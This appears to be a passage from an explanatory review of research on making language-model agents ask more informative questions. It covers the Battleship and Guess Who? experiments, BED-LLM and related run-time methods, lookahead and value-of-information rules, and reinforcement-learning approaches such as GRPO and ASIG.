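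The choice of simulated user did not change the main finding. On 24 of the tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was unworkable 14 times with the ordinary version and 16 times with the realistic one, compared with once or twice when it received all the facts at the start. The human sessions are also an imperfect standard, because the participants were not dispatchers or nurses, so they worked from written notes and could see a check of each plan. A busy expert working from memory might leave out more or mention a problem before the agent asks.

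### Questions without a hidden answer

All of these tests have a correct answer or a best plan, but a journalist or recruiter often has neither and may not know what is worth finding out until it comes up. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who unexpectedly learns that a job candidate worked at NASA and can then ask about the candidate's mission and role there.

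In an October 2026 study, 11 open models judged whether particular pieces of information were worth pursuing for a given purpose. The models agreed only moderately, with most pairwise correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. Without a correct answer to compare against, these figures can't show which model has better judgement, but they suggest that two interviewers built on different models could ask the same person about quite different things.

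## What did the Battleship experiments find about people and models?

The Battleship experiments measured questions from people and language models on the same scale, and tested how well each used the answers. They began with a study of people, *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018), which showed 40 participants 18 partly uncovered boards, each a 6 by 6 grid with three hidden ships. For each board, a participant could type one question that could be answered with a single word, number or coordinate. The researchers discarded questions that broke the rules or were too hard to model, which left 605. For each remaining question, they wrote a small program that computed its answer on any possible board, and used the programs to calculate the question's expected information gain.

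Only 3% of the questions people asked were about something the board already showed, but people seldom asked the most informative questions. On every board, the largest cluster of questions was much less informative than the best ones. Nearly a third of all questions were about how many tiles a particular ship had. Only 8% were about the position of part of a ship, as in "At what location is the top left part of the red ship?", though such questions can be especially informative because they have many possible answers.

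In two further experiments, participants judged questions they had not written and strongly preferred the best ones. So people could recognise a good question but often failed to think of one. The payment may have contributed to this failure, because participants in the first experiment earned 20 cents for any valid question, however informative it was.

In *Question asking as program generation*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017) had already built a model that composed such programs itself. The model had to favour simple questions as well as informative ones to produce questions like those people ask. In 2019, Rothe and colleagues found that people also adapt their questions to a new goal and to earlier answers.

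If composing a good question is harder than recognising one, an obvious remedy is to generate several and calculate which is best. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), by Gabriel Grand, Valerio Pepe, Jacob Andreas and Joshua Tenenbaum, tried this, using a language model to generate the questions. It covered only single questions, so it could not show whether better questions led to better play. The same four researchers examined whole games in their October 2025 study.

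### The game and its human players

In Collaborative Battleship, two players work as a team. The Captain starts with an 8 by 8 grid with every tile covered. Four ships, each two to five tiles long, take up about 13 of the 64 tiles. The Spotter sees the whole board but may answer only "yes" or "no", so the Captain cannot ask for the coordinates of every ship. On each turn, the Captain either asks a question or fires at a tile to uncover it. The Captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots, and the game ends when the team sinks every ship or runs out of shots.

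Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people online and paired them. Each pair played six games, swapping roles between games, for a total of 126. A hit added 20 cents to a player's bonus and a miss subtracted 10. Captains averaged 8.2 questions and 28.3 shots per game. Pairs that asked more questions tended to aim better (rank correlation 0.68), though careful players might do both without one causing the other.

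The games also yielded BattleshipQA, a test set of 931 questions whose answers the researchers had checked. The human Spotters had answered 92.5% of them correctly. Some of the wrong answers came from vague wording. When one Captain asked "Is red close to green?", the Spotter said no, but everyone who later checked the question said yes. Another Spotter gave a false answer that helped. When the Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical, the Spotter wrongly said yes, and the Captain's next shot hit the green ship.

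### How the method works

The board allows about a billion arrangements of ships. A computer could list them all, but running every possible question on each one would take too long. Grand and colleagues therefore represent the Captain's belief as a weighted sample of boards that fit the uncovered tiles. A language model translates each question into a short Python program that returns "yes" or "no" for any board, and running the program on the sample shows how likely each answer is.

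For example, suppose the sample contains 1,000 equally weighted boards, and 400 of them have a ship in row C. The Captain asks whether there is a ship in row C, and the Spotter says yes. The method assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, so it multiplies the weights of those 400 boards by 0.9 and the weights of the other 600 by 0.1. The boards with a ship in row C now hold

$$\frac{400\times 0.9}{400\times 0.9+600\times 0.1}\approx 86\%$$

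of the total weight, up from 40%.

Three rules use this belief:

- *The question rule.* The language model proposes up to ten questions, and the software picks the one with the highest expected information gain, allowing for wrong answers.
- *The shot rule.* For each covered tile, the software adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship there. It fires at the tile with the largest total.
- *The timing rule.* The software compares the best available chance of a hit now with the chance it expects to have after asking the best question. It multiplies the later chance by 0.95, and asks only if the result is still higher than the chance now.

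Suppose the best tile has a 50% chance of being a hit, and the Captain can ask a question whose two answers are equally likely. After a "yes", the best tile would have a 70% chance, and after a "no", a different tile would be best, with a 54% chance. The average is 62%, which the discount reduces to 59%. That is still above 50%, so the Captain asks. If the average were 52%, the discounted figure would be 49.4% and the Captain would fire.

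The discount is essential because, by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, a free question never lowers the best chance on average. Without the discount, the rule would favour asking whenever an answer might change the Captain's aim, however slightly. The rule looks only one step ahead because planning further is very hard to compute.

### Results for three models

Grand and colleagues tested Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 as Captains. Each version of each Captain played 54 games, three on each of the 18 boards that people had played. GPT-5 was always the Spotter, so that differences in the answers would not affect the comparison.

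The *targeting score* combines precision, the share of shots that hit, with recall, the share of ship tiles that the Captain found:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A Captain who finds all 13 ship tiles in 26 shots has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so scores 0.67. The researchers also calculated win rates by comparing pairs of finished games on the same board. The Captain who sank all the ships in fewer shots won, regardless of how many questions each had asked.

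| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Bits per question | Wins against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.35 | – |
| Shot rule only, no questions | 0.614 | 0 | – | 46% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 8% |
| with question rule | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.47 | 11% |
| with shot rule | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.27 | 62% |
| with both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.48 | 78% |
| with all three rules | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.49 | 83% |
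| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.30 | 20% |
| with question rule | 0.471 | 14.3 | 0.48 | 20% |
| with shot rule | 0.727 | 12.0 | 0.35 | 75% |
| with both | 0.753 | 11.6 | 0.50 | 81% |
| with all three rules | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.51 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| with question rule | 0.698 | 7.7 | 0.50 | 65% |
| with shot rule | 0.708 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 70% |
| with both | 0.722 | 7.2 | 0.50 | 76% |

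The question rule cut the share of redundant questions from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o. A question was redundant if the Captain could already have worked out the answer. The rule also raised Llama's average information gain by 0.227 bits, the largest increase of the three models. At the assumed error rate, a yes/no question can gain at most 0.531 bits. Llama's questions reached 88% of that maximum, and GPT-5's reached 94%.

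### Why better questions barely helped

The question rule nearly doubled the information in Llama's questions but raised its targeting score only from 0.367 to 0.393. GPT-4o gained even less. The shot rule had a much larger effect, raising Llama's score to 0.685 when Llama still chose its own questions but the software chose the shots. Llama had evidently been getting useful answers but failing to act on them.

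Choosing shots well is especially important in a game this large. If all the arrangements of ships were equally likely, locating the ships would take about 30 bits of information, and 15 of the best possible questions would provide only about 8. The Captain has to learn the rest from its shots, and after each one it has to work out which arrangements still fit everything it knows.

Better questions helped Llama more when the software chose the shots, raising its score from 0.685 to 0.741. GPT-4o's gain was still small, from 0.727 to 0.753, about the same as when it chose its own shots. The results show that good questions are not enough on their own, but only Llama's suggest that they become much more valuable when the shots are better chosen.

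The Captain that asked no questions used only the shot rule and no language model, yet it scored as well as people who asked eight questions per game. Replacing Llama with this program would have raised the score by 0.247, more than three-fifths of the 0.397 that Llama gained from all three rules. So software that calculates where the ships could be accounts for much of the "superhuman" play that Grand and colleagues report for a weak model.

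Asking 15 questions still saved about eight shots. The program that never asked needed 28.8 shots on average, and Llama with all three rules needed 21.0.

The timing rule raised the targeting score only slightly, by 0.023 for Llama and 0.029 for GPT-4o. It mainly spread the questions out over the game. Without it, Llama tended to use all its questions at the start, whereas people and GPT-5 asked several early and saved others for later.

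### What GPT-5 did without help

GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the question and shot rules. Its score changed by between −0.018 and +0.006, which could easily be chance. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use effective versions of these strategies internally. The shot rule is the better evidence for this. If GPT-5 had aimed much worse than the software, letting the software choose its shots would have improved its score, as it did for the other two models.

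Llama with all three rules nevertheless beat GPT-5 in 67% of the paired games, up from 0% without them, most likely because it asked 15 questions per game and GPT-5 asked 8. The average gains from these questions add up to about 7.3 bits for Llama and about 3.8 for GPT-5.

Llama used 1.8 fewer shots than GPT-5 but asked seven more questions, which carried no penalty in the game but would in many real settings. If each question had counted as more than about a quarter of a shot, GPT-5 would have been the better Captain. GPT-5 may have held back because it was instructed to find the ships "as efficiently as possible" without being told that questions carried no penalty. The timing rule might have led GPT-5 to ask more, but the researchers did not test this because of the expense.

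The comparison with people also depends on whether questions count as turns. MIT EECS describes winning as finishing in fewer turns, but that is true only if they don't count. Counting both shots and questions, Llama with all three rules took 36.0 turns on average and people took 36.5. A Captain would ask fewer questions if they counted as turns, so these totals do not show how well it would do under that scoring.

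The human players were also not specialists, and the study did not require any experience of Battleship. Pepe, who has since joined OpenAI, told MIT EECS that expert players are "still hard to beat for all models".

Running the Captain for 54 games cost $1.44 for Llama with all three rules, $50.82 for GPT-4o with all three, and $143.83 for GPT-5 alone. The claim that Llama beat GPT-5 at about 1% of the cost is based on these figures. However, GPT-5 was the Spotter in Llama's games too, and the $1.44 leaves out that cost because it prices every token at Llama's rate. Someone paying for both roles would save a smaller share.

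### Answering questions with code

The same study tested 15 models as Spotters on the 931 questions from the human games. Models that answered directly ranged from GPT-4o-mini, which was right 52.5% of the time and so little better than a coin toss, to o3, which was right 92.8% of the time and matched people. (Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower still, but mainly because it often ignored the required answer format.)

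The researchers then had each model write a Python program to work out the answer. For "Does E7 have a part of a ship?", the program looks up the tile in row E, column 7 and returns "yes" if it contains a ship. The model no longer has to find the tile by reading a grid of numbers. Writing code raised accuracy by an average of 13.2 percentage points, and code combined with written reasoning raised it by 14.7.

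The models that started out worst tended to gain the most with code and reasoning. GPT-4o-mini rose from 52.5% to 82.8%, GPT-4.1 from 75.2% to 90.9%, and Claude Opus 4 from 86.8% to 94.4%. GPT-5 gained less than two points, and o3 lost more than one point.

A program can also run without errors but answer the wrong question. In one example from Grand and colleagues, a player asks about undiscovered ships in row E, but the program searches column 5. Mistakes were more common when a question was vague or ambiguous, or when it depended on the state of the game or on what the players had said earlier. For example, one Captain asked whether any horizontal ships were left and then asked "is it in either row c or e?", so the Spotter had to know what "it" meant before a program could help.

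About 41% of the human questions were in this more difficult group. People answered them almost as accurately as the simple ones (91.9%, compared with 92.8%). GPT-4o with code and reasoning was 95.3% accurate on simple questions and 79.4% accurate on difficult ones. Code improved both figures, but the gap between them grew from 12 points to 16. Claude Sonnet 4 with code was the most accurate model on the difficult questions, at 90.0%.

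Robert Hawkins, a linguist at Stanford who was not involved in the study, told MIT EECS that the real bottleneck is not just calculating the best questions but "the pragmatic reasoning needed to make the most of their answers". The 41% figure gives this view some support, because these are ordinary questions that people asked while trying to win.

### Guess Who?

To test whether the method works in another game, the researchers adapted Guess Who?, in which a player identifies a hidden character by asking about traits such as hair colour or glasses. They used 100 characters instead of 24 and allowed eight yes/no questions and one guess. Eight correct answers can distinguish up to 256 characters, so a good player should usually succeed. The researchers didn't need a rule for when to guess, because the best plan is to use all eight questions first.

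Each version played 60 games, and GPT-5 again gave the answers. The guess rule, the equivalent of the shot rule, picks the most probable character.

| Version | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 62% |
| with question rule | 45% | 73% |
| with guess rule | 55% | 67% |
| with both | 72% | 90% |

In Guess Who?, better questions helped on their own, by 15 points for Llama and 11 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gained more from better questions than from better guessing. The finding that better questions barely improve play is therefore partly specific to Battleship. The likely reason is that answers are easier to use in Guess Who? The model has a written list of all 100 characters and needs to compare it with eight answers only once, whereas a Battleship Captain must reconsider an enormous number of unseen arrangements before every shot.

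### Could the method work for a patient or an experiment?

Grand and colleagues present their work as relevant to scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, and refer to "high-stakes settings". In the game, however, a miss cost a human player only 10 cents. The game also treats all misses as equally bad, so the Captain can simply fire at the tile most likely to hold a ship. A doctor who followed the same rule would treat the most likely illness, even when a less likely one was far more dangerous to miss. In principle, a straightforward solution is to choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

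The need to sample possible worlds is a more serious obstacle. In Battleship, the rules define every legal board, and a program can work out how a truthful Spotter would answer any clear question about it. To apply the method to a tired patient, the software would have to generate a varied set of possible patients in realistic proportions, each with particular illnesses, medicines and habits. It would then have to keep only those consistent with what the real patient had already said, and predict how each would answer the next question. No rules give the probability that an anaemic patient would say, for example, that she doesn't get out of breath on the stairs because she has started taking the lift.

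Errors are also harder to model with patients. In Battleship, the assumed rate of one wrong answer in ten was somewhat cautious for GPT-5, which got only 6% of the human players' questions wrong when it used code and reasoning. Patients differ in how reliable they are, and a patient who has forgotten a medicine will probably forget it again when the doctor repeats the question. If the software treated the two replies as independent, it would assign too high a probability to what the patient said.

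Grand and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They propose that future systems learn a model of the possible worlds instead of relying on one written by hand. A system might write this model as code, or learn to generate possible worlds the way image generators produce pictures. They also suggest estimating each answerer's reliability during the conversation instead of fixing it in advance.

The study did not test either proposal. Guess Who? is a small step towards the first, because its instructions called for a language model, rather than a hand-written program, to judge which characters fitted each answer. But the list of characters was complete, whereas a learned model might leave out the right diagnosis, just as the assistant never considered thyroid disease in the tired patient.

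The researchers are cautious about how far the results extend. According to MIT EECS, they describe the game as a somewhat simple test bed and want to try settings with far more options. Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* (2026) notes that chemical and biological samples are harder to interpret than Battleship boards, but reports that Pepe thinks the methods will probably still apply to scientific decisions. Yuanqi Du, a researcher in AI for chemistry who did not take part, said that understanding the whole hypothesis space is "the hardest part," and he expects the framework to be useful for measuring whether models are getting better at choosing hypotheses.

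How hard this is depends on the problem. A chemist trying to identify a compound may be able to list the structures that fit its formula and use software to predict how each would behave in a measurement. That is much closer to Battleship than a consultation is, although real measurements are noisier than a Spotter's answers. If nobody can list the possibilities in advance, an agent needs another source of hypotheses. BED-LLM uses the language model itself.

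## How can a model ask better questions without being retrained?

A *run-time method* is software that runs alongside a model while it is in use, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Battleship rules are one example. For problems without a ready-made list of possibilities, most methods use the loop from the first section, with the language model carrying out most of the steps. The model lists hypotheses that fit the conversation so far and proposes candidate questions. It then predicts how the answerer would reply to each question if each hypothesis were true. The software uses these predictions to score the questions and asks the one with the best score. After the reply, it discards the hypotheses that the answer rules out, or gives them less weight, and starts again.

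BED-LLM, which Choudhury and colleagues published in August 2025, scores candidate questions by expected information gain. In Twenty Questions, it aims for 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions on every turn, which means up to 225 predictions before each question.

Take the earlier game about a famous man born in the twentieth century. The model proposes Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy, Elvis Presley and some others. With Choudhury and colleagues' invented figures, five questions would score as follows, in bits:

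| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the asker knew the man | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The first two questions are useless because nobody on the list was born in Antarctica and the asker already knows the century. The artist question splits the list unevenly, and its answer would be somewhat uncertain even if the asker knew who the man was, perhaps because it is unclear whether an actor counts. Many earlier methods ranked questions only by how unpredictable their answers were, because they assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer to every question. They would have ranked the metal question second,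 above the artist question.

### Why a model's beliefs are incoherent

In probability theory, the chance that two things are both true does not depend on which of them comes first in the calculation. Language models break this rule. Suppose that a model names Obama 20% of the time when someone asks it for a man who fits the answers so far. If the prompt then states that the man is Obama, the model gives a 99% probability that he is not European. The combination "Obama, not European" therefore has a probability of about 0.20. Now reverse the order. The model first gives a 50% probability that the man is not European, and once it has read that answer, it names Obama 60% of the time. The same combination now has a probability of 0.30. (These figures are invented too.) With $\theta$ for the man, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer,

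$$P(\theta)\,P(y\mid\theta,x)\ \neq\ P(y\mid x)\,P(\theta\mid x,y)$$

The model computes each factor in a separate run on different text, so the two products may differ. The same question can therefore have two different information gains.

BED-LLM starts from a hypothesis, such as the man being guessed, and predicts the answer to a question. This order needs exact probabilities only for the few possible answers, and a sample of hypotheses is enough. The reverse order, which predicts the hypothesis from the answer, needs exact probabilities for every hypothesis the model might produce. Those probabilities mean little if the hypothesis is a paragraph about somebody's taste in films, because the model could describe the same taste in many ways. Choudhury and colleagues expect the reverse order to work better when the hypotheses are simple and the answers are complex, as when a patient's long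 account is used to choose between two diagnoses. In Twenty Questions, the reverse order did much worse and took about 41 hours to play 100 games, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM.

### Forgotten answers and favourite guesses

Models also fail to use answers they have already received. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had been told that the target was male and associated with civil rights, but its 15 suggestions included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis.

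Sampling can also make the asker overconfident. When the researchers drew 200 names independently after two rounds of a game, most were those of a few very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. An asker that relied on this sample would overestimate how close it was to the answer and undervalue questions that separate the less famous candidates.

BED-LLM makes three corrections:

- *Filtering.* The software checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. It rejects the hypothesis if the model gives any of those answers a probability below 20% when the hypothesis is true. Survivors stay on the list for the next turn, and the model adds new ones.
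- *Forced diversity.* The model writes a whole list at once instead of naming one person at a time, and its instructions call for variety in whatever features the clues leave open.
- *A uniform prior.* The software removes duplicates and gives every remaining hypothesis the same probability, however readily the model named it.

Filtering is essential, evidently because careful scoring doesn't help when the hypotheses behind the scores are wrong. Without filtering, the average success rate in Twenty Questions fell from 71% to 27%, slightly below the 30% the models achieved with no method at all.

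The uniform prior suits a game whose targets range from common to obscure, but would be a poor choice in a clinic. If an assistant gave depression and anaemia equal odds in the tired patient, a "yes" to the question about breathlessness would raise the probability of anaemia to 75%, compared with 31% using the real frequencies. The recipe allows a different prior, so the software could use measured frequencies where they exist.

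### Results on Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. The asker knew the category but never saw the list of targets. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions. When the same model played both asker and answerer, the gain ranged from 16 points (Llama-3.1-8B on things) to 72 points (Mistral-Large on celebrities). The table shows these same-model results as percentages, averaged over the six models.

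| How the asker chooses its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks directly | 36 | 28 | 27 |
| Model reasons in writing, then asks | 44 | 41 | 34 |
| Model picks from a list of candidates | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Software picks the most even split | 75 | 52 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 86 | 74 | 52 |

The even-split method uses the same filter as BED-LLM but assumes that each hypothesis determines the answer to a question. Across all three categories, it accounts for about 25 of the 40 points that BED-LLM gained in these games. Calculating information gain in full added the other 15 and helped most with celebrities.

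The comparison with direct prompting also can't separate the effect of better questions from that of better guesses, because the plain model guessed without the filter. Comparing BED-LLM with the even-split method avoids this problem, so it is the fairer test of how BED-LLM chooses questions.

In the third row, the model saw the same kind of candidate questions as BED-LLM but had to judge for itself which was the most informative, and it did far worse than BED-LLM. This is roughly the opposite of what Rothe and colleagues found in people, who could recognise a good Battleship question but often failed to think of one.

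### Film tastes and mismatched models

The second test was about a person's taste in films, which is harder to identify than an animal. The researchers took 200 people's real film ratings and had OpenAI's o3 turn each person's ratings into a paragraph about their preferences. The asker put five multiple-choice questions to a model that played the person, then recommended ten films, which the answering model rated from 1 to 5.

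BED-LLM's recommendations received the highest ratings, though direct prompting came closer to BED-LLM here than in Twenty Questions. Choosing questions by unpredictability alone did not improve on direct prompting.

BED-LLM uses the asker's own model to predict answers, so its predictions could be unrealistically good when the same model also plays the user. The researchers therefore tested it with different models as asker and answerer. The advantage in Twenty Questions persisted, and with films it was clearest when the two models came from different families. These results are encouraging, but two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person, and no person rated the films.

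### Looking several questions ahead

BED-LLM is greedy, but an earlier run-time method, *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has the model simulate how a conversation might continue. For each candidate question, the model sorts the possibilities into those that would bring a "yes" and those that would bring a "no". It then proposes follow-up questions for each group, up to three questions deep. The software adds up the information gained along each branch and picks the first question with the best average total. The tree grows quickly, reaching 216 branches at a depth of three questions if each step has three candidates with two possible answers each.

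Across five models and five sets of problems, the method raised success rates by an average of 38.1% in relative terms. For example, when GPT-4 had the list of 111 targets in Twenty Questions, its success rate rose about 21 percentage points, from 50.5% to 71.2%.

Little of this may have come from looking ahead, since Hu and colleagues found that planning a single step was already effective. The method also had a serious flaw, which they acknowledged. Each answer rules out possibilities completely, even though a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19.

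*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same 111 targets, Uncertainty of Thoughts succeeded in 60.4% of games, only slightly more than the 57.7% for direct prompting. The researchers then softened the rule so that a contradicted hypothesis kept 30% of the weight of one that fitted the answer. A true target that lost weight through one bad answer could then draw level with a rival as soon as the rival was contradicted once. This change, together with a rule that stopped the game at 80% confidence, raised success to 90.1% but lengthened the average game from 7 questions to 13. Both versions planned equally far ahead, so the gain came from handling answers better.

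On the harder detective cases from AR-Bench, the same change raised success only from 29% to 33%. CA-BED, which also uses graded predictions instead of sorting into "yes" and "no" groups, reached 46%.

BED-LLM's filter could cause similar damage. Suppose the target is a koala, and the answerer loosely says "yes" to "Is it a bear?" If the asker's model assigns only a 10% probability to "yes" for a koala, the filter rejects koalas on that turn and every later one.

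Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) tested lookahead more directly in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. They simulated animal games with questions from GPT-5 and compared two ways of choosing the first question. The greedy choice left 28.0 possible animals after two questions, and the choice that looked two questions ahead left 25.8. Over three questions, the figures were 20.3 and 18.0. The improvements are modest and rest on only eight simulated continuations per question, so luck may have contributed. Lookahead should matter more in problems like the two coins under cups, where no single question is informative.

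### Asking only when the answer is worth the trouble

Dong and colleagues follow much the same recipe but use the cost rule described earlier, which scores each question by its value of information minus its cost. Their model states a probability for every hypothesis, then estimates those probabilities again for each answer it might receive. The study, from January 2026, used four tasks:

- **Animals.** The agent identifies one of 100 animals, and a right answer earns 1 point.
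- **Diagnosis.** It identifies one of 15 diseases, and a right answer earns 10 points.
- **Flights.** It sees which flights a user chose on five earlier occasions and predicts which of three new ones the user will prefer. The flights differ in eight features, such as price and number of stops.
- **Shopping.** It buys a product on a simulated website after the researchers have removed details such as size or colour from the request. GPT-4o scores the purchase from 0 to 1.

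The table gives GPT-4.1's average scores after subtracting a penalty for the questions it asked. The first two tasks have one combined score, which is the sum of the scores from ten animal games and one medical case.

| Task | Cost per question | No questions | Best fixed number | Best confidence limit | Value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.70 | 14.40 | 11.49 | 14.14 |
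| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 0.70 | 8.30 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The value rule did best on flights. With the lower penalty for asking, it predicted the user's choice as well as an agent that always asked four questions, but asked only 1.5 on average.

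Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The rule clearly lost in the two high-cost tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash described earlier and fell slightly short in two other conditions, so the count must treat small shortfalls as matches. However, the comparison favours the alternatives, because the researchers tried several fixed numbers and confidence limits and compared the rule with whichever performed best. An agent at work could not know in advance which one that would be.

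The scoring was simpler than real life. Every correct diagnosis earned the same 10 points, so missing appendicitis was no worse than missing constipation. The fifteenth question also lowered the score by as much as the first, although a real user would probably find it more annoying.

### When the right answer is not on the list

BED-LLM has to generate its own list of hypotheses, whereas the agent in Dong and colleagues' guessing tasks has a complete list of animals or diseases. BED-LLM's scores for questions are correct only if its list is a fair sample of what might be true. If the target is a lizard but all 15 hypotheses are mammals, "Is it a mammal?" scores zero because the answer is "yes" for every hypothesis, even though asking it would reveal the mistake. "Does it have hooves?" may get a high score for dividing the mammals evenly, though it does little to identify a lizard.

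Kriz and colleagues measured the effect of training a model with such scores. A model trained with scores based on 100 mammals identified 16.7% of animals in a mixed test, while one trained with scores based on 100 varied animals identified 41.3%.

Knowing the possibilities also makes a large difference at run time. In one of Hu and colleagues' medical tests, GPT-4 with Uncertainty of Thoughts diagnosed 97.0% of cases when it had the list of five diseases and 49.1% when it had to think of the diseases itself. Most of that gap arises because choosing among five diseases is much easier. Misleading scores can't explain most of it, because GPT-4 without the method fell by about as much, from 91.3% to 44.2%.

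BED-LLM's list of hypotheses is never final, because the model proposes new ones as the game goes on. If the answers contradict all the mammals on the list, the filter removes them and the model must suggest something else. The results on celebrities, where the asker was given no list of candidates, indicate that this often works.

However, the correction works only if an answer contradicts the wrong hypotheses. The patient with an underactive thyroid gave answers that also fitted depression, so the filter would keep depression and nothing would trigger a search for another explanation. An agent could reserve some probability for "none of these", but it would then have to predict how a patient with an illness not on its list would answer.

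### Slow questions and outside tests

All these predictions take time. In Choudhury and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5-72B, 100 animal games took 2 hours 29 minutes with BED-LLM and 26 minutes with direct prompting. Others found a much larger difference. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found that BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long as the plain model. In Kriz and colleagues' tests, a game took about 40 minutes with BED-LLM and 39 seconds with a model they had trained to ask good questions.

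Some of this time may be avoidable. The predictions for different hypotheses do not depend on one another, so a computer can make many at once. Fewer hypotheses may also be enough. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, five questions ranked in the same order with ten hypotheses as with 85. The delay would hardly matter before a biopsy or a week-long experiment, but few people would wait minutes for each question in a chat.

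The July 2026 comparison by Hartmann and colleagues also raises doubts about the method's reliability. They tested BED-LLM against plain models and models trained to ask informative questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, BED-LLM beat both on plants but fell well below both on animals. BED-LLM had earlier raised the scores of all six of Choudhury and colleagues' models by at least 39 points on the same 100 animals. Model size alone doesn't explain the reversal, since the smaller Llama-3.1-8B had gone from 8% to 63%.

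Defenders can point out that Hartmann and colleagues tested a reimplementation, not the original software. Their version had to name a specific animal once fewer than three candidates remained, whereas the original normally waits until only one is left. A wrong guess uses up a turn. Choudhury and colleagues also checked the asker's best guess after every turn without using up a turn, while Hartmann and colleagues counted only guesses made within the asker's 20 questions. Most other settings came from the original study, but they may not suit every model, since Choudhury and colleagues noticed that models respond differently to the steps that encourage diversity.

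These differences may not be the whole explanation, because Kriz and colleagues also got disappointing results. With a small Gemma 4 model, BED-LLM was only modestly better than the same model reasoning on its own, and in some categories worse than the model without reasoning. Kriz and colleagues suspect that the model's predictions were too poor to support the calculation. That would fit with BED-LLM failing without its filter. For example, if a model wrongly believes that a platypus does not lay eggs, a truthful answer about eggs will remove the platypus from the list.

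When the predictions are good, calculating the information gain can still work better than relying on a stronger model's judgement. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, an October 2026 study of how models select experiments, explicit calculation extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted frontier model.

The advantage appeared in two of the three domains, and the two approaches tied in the third. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also reports that more accurate probabilities led to better experiments only when the software calculated the gain explicitly.

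A run-time method also needs no training examples, so a developer can apply it to any task for which the model can list hypotheses and predict answers. Trained skills may not transfer as easily. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to copy the questions of an ideal Bayesian asker and found that the skill did not carry over to tasks left out of training.

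## Can good questioning be trained into a model?

Training can teach a model to ask better questions without slowing it down, because once its weights are adjusted, the model needs no extra computation before each question. Studies published between 2024 and 2026 report clear gains on the tasks the models were trained on, but the evidence that the skill carries over to other tasks, particularly medical ones, is much weaker.

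### Sharing out the credit

The main difficulty is that success is known only at the end. A model that wins Twenty Questions on turn 14 may have asked six useful questions and eight pointless ones, and the win doesn't show which ones helped. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

In an early approach, *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) sampled several questions at a time, scored them by expected information gain rather than by the final result, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Hartmann and colleagues object that such a fixed set of examples can't adapt as the model's questions change.

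Most later work uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, or *reward*. The usual method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and the software compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

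Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and that of the others less likely. Suppose a model plays four games, wins one for a reward of 1, and gets 0 for the rest. $A_i$ is 1.73 for the win and −0.58 for each loss. Plain GRPO assigns the same 1.73 to every question in the winning game, including the pointless ones.

If the model loses every game in the group, it learns nothing because there are no wins to compare with the losses. This is common for a weak model. One that wins 7.6% of its games will lose all eight games in a group more than half the time.

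### Rewarding each question for its information

Amortised Sequential Information Gathering (ASIG), which Hartmann and colleagues published in July 2026, gives questions a reward of their own. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on 1,000 Twenty Questions targets from 20 categories such as fruits, rivers and TV shows. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model plays games against a larger model that knows the target. Positions from these games become starting points.
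2. From each starting point, the model plays eight separate continuations of up to three questions.
3. The software scores the first question of each continuation by expected information gain, using BED-LLM's calculation. A perfectly even split earns 1.
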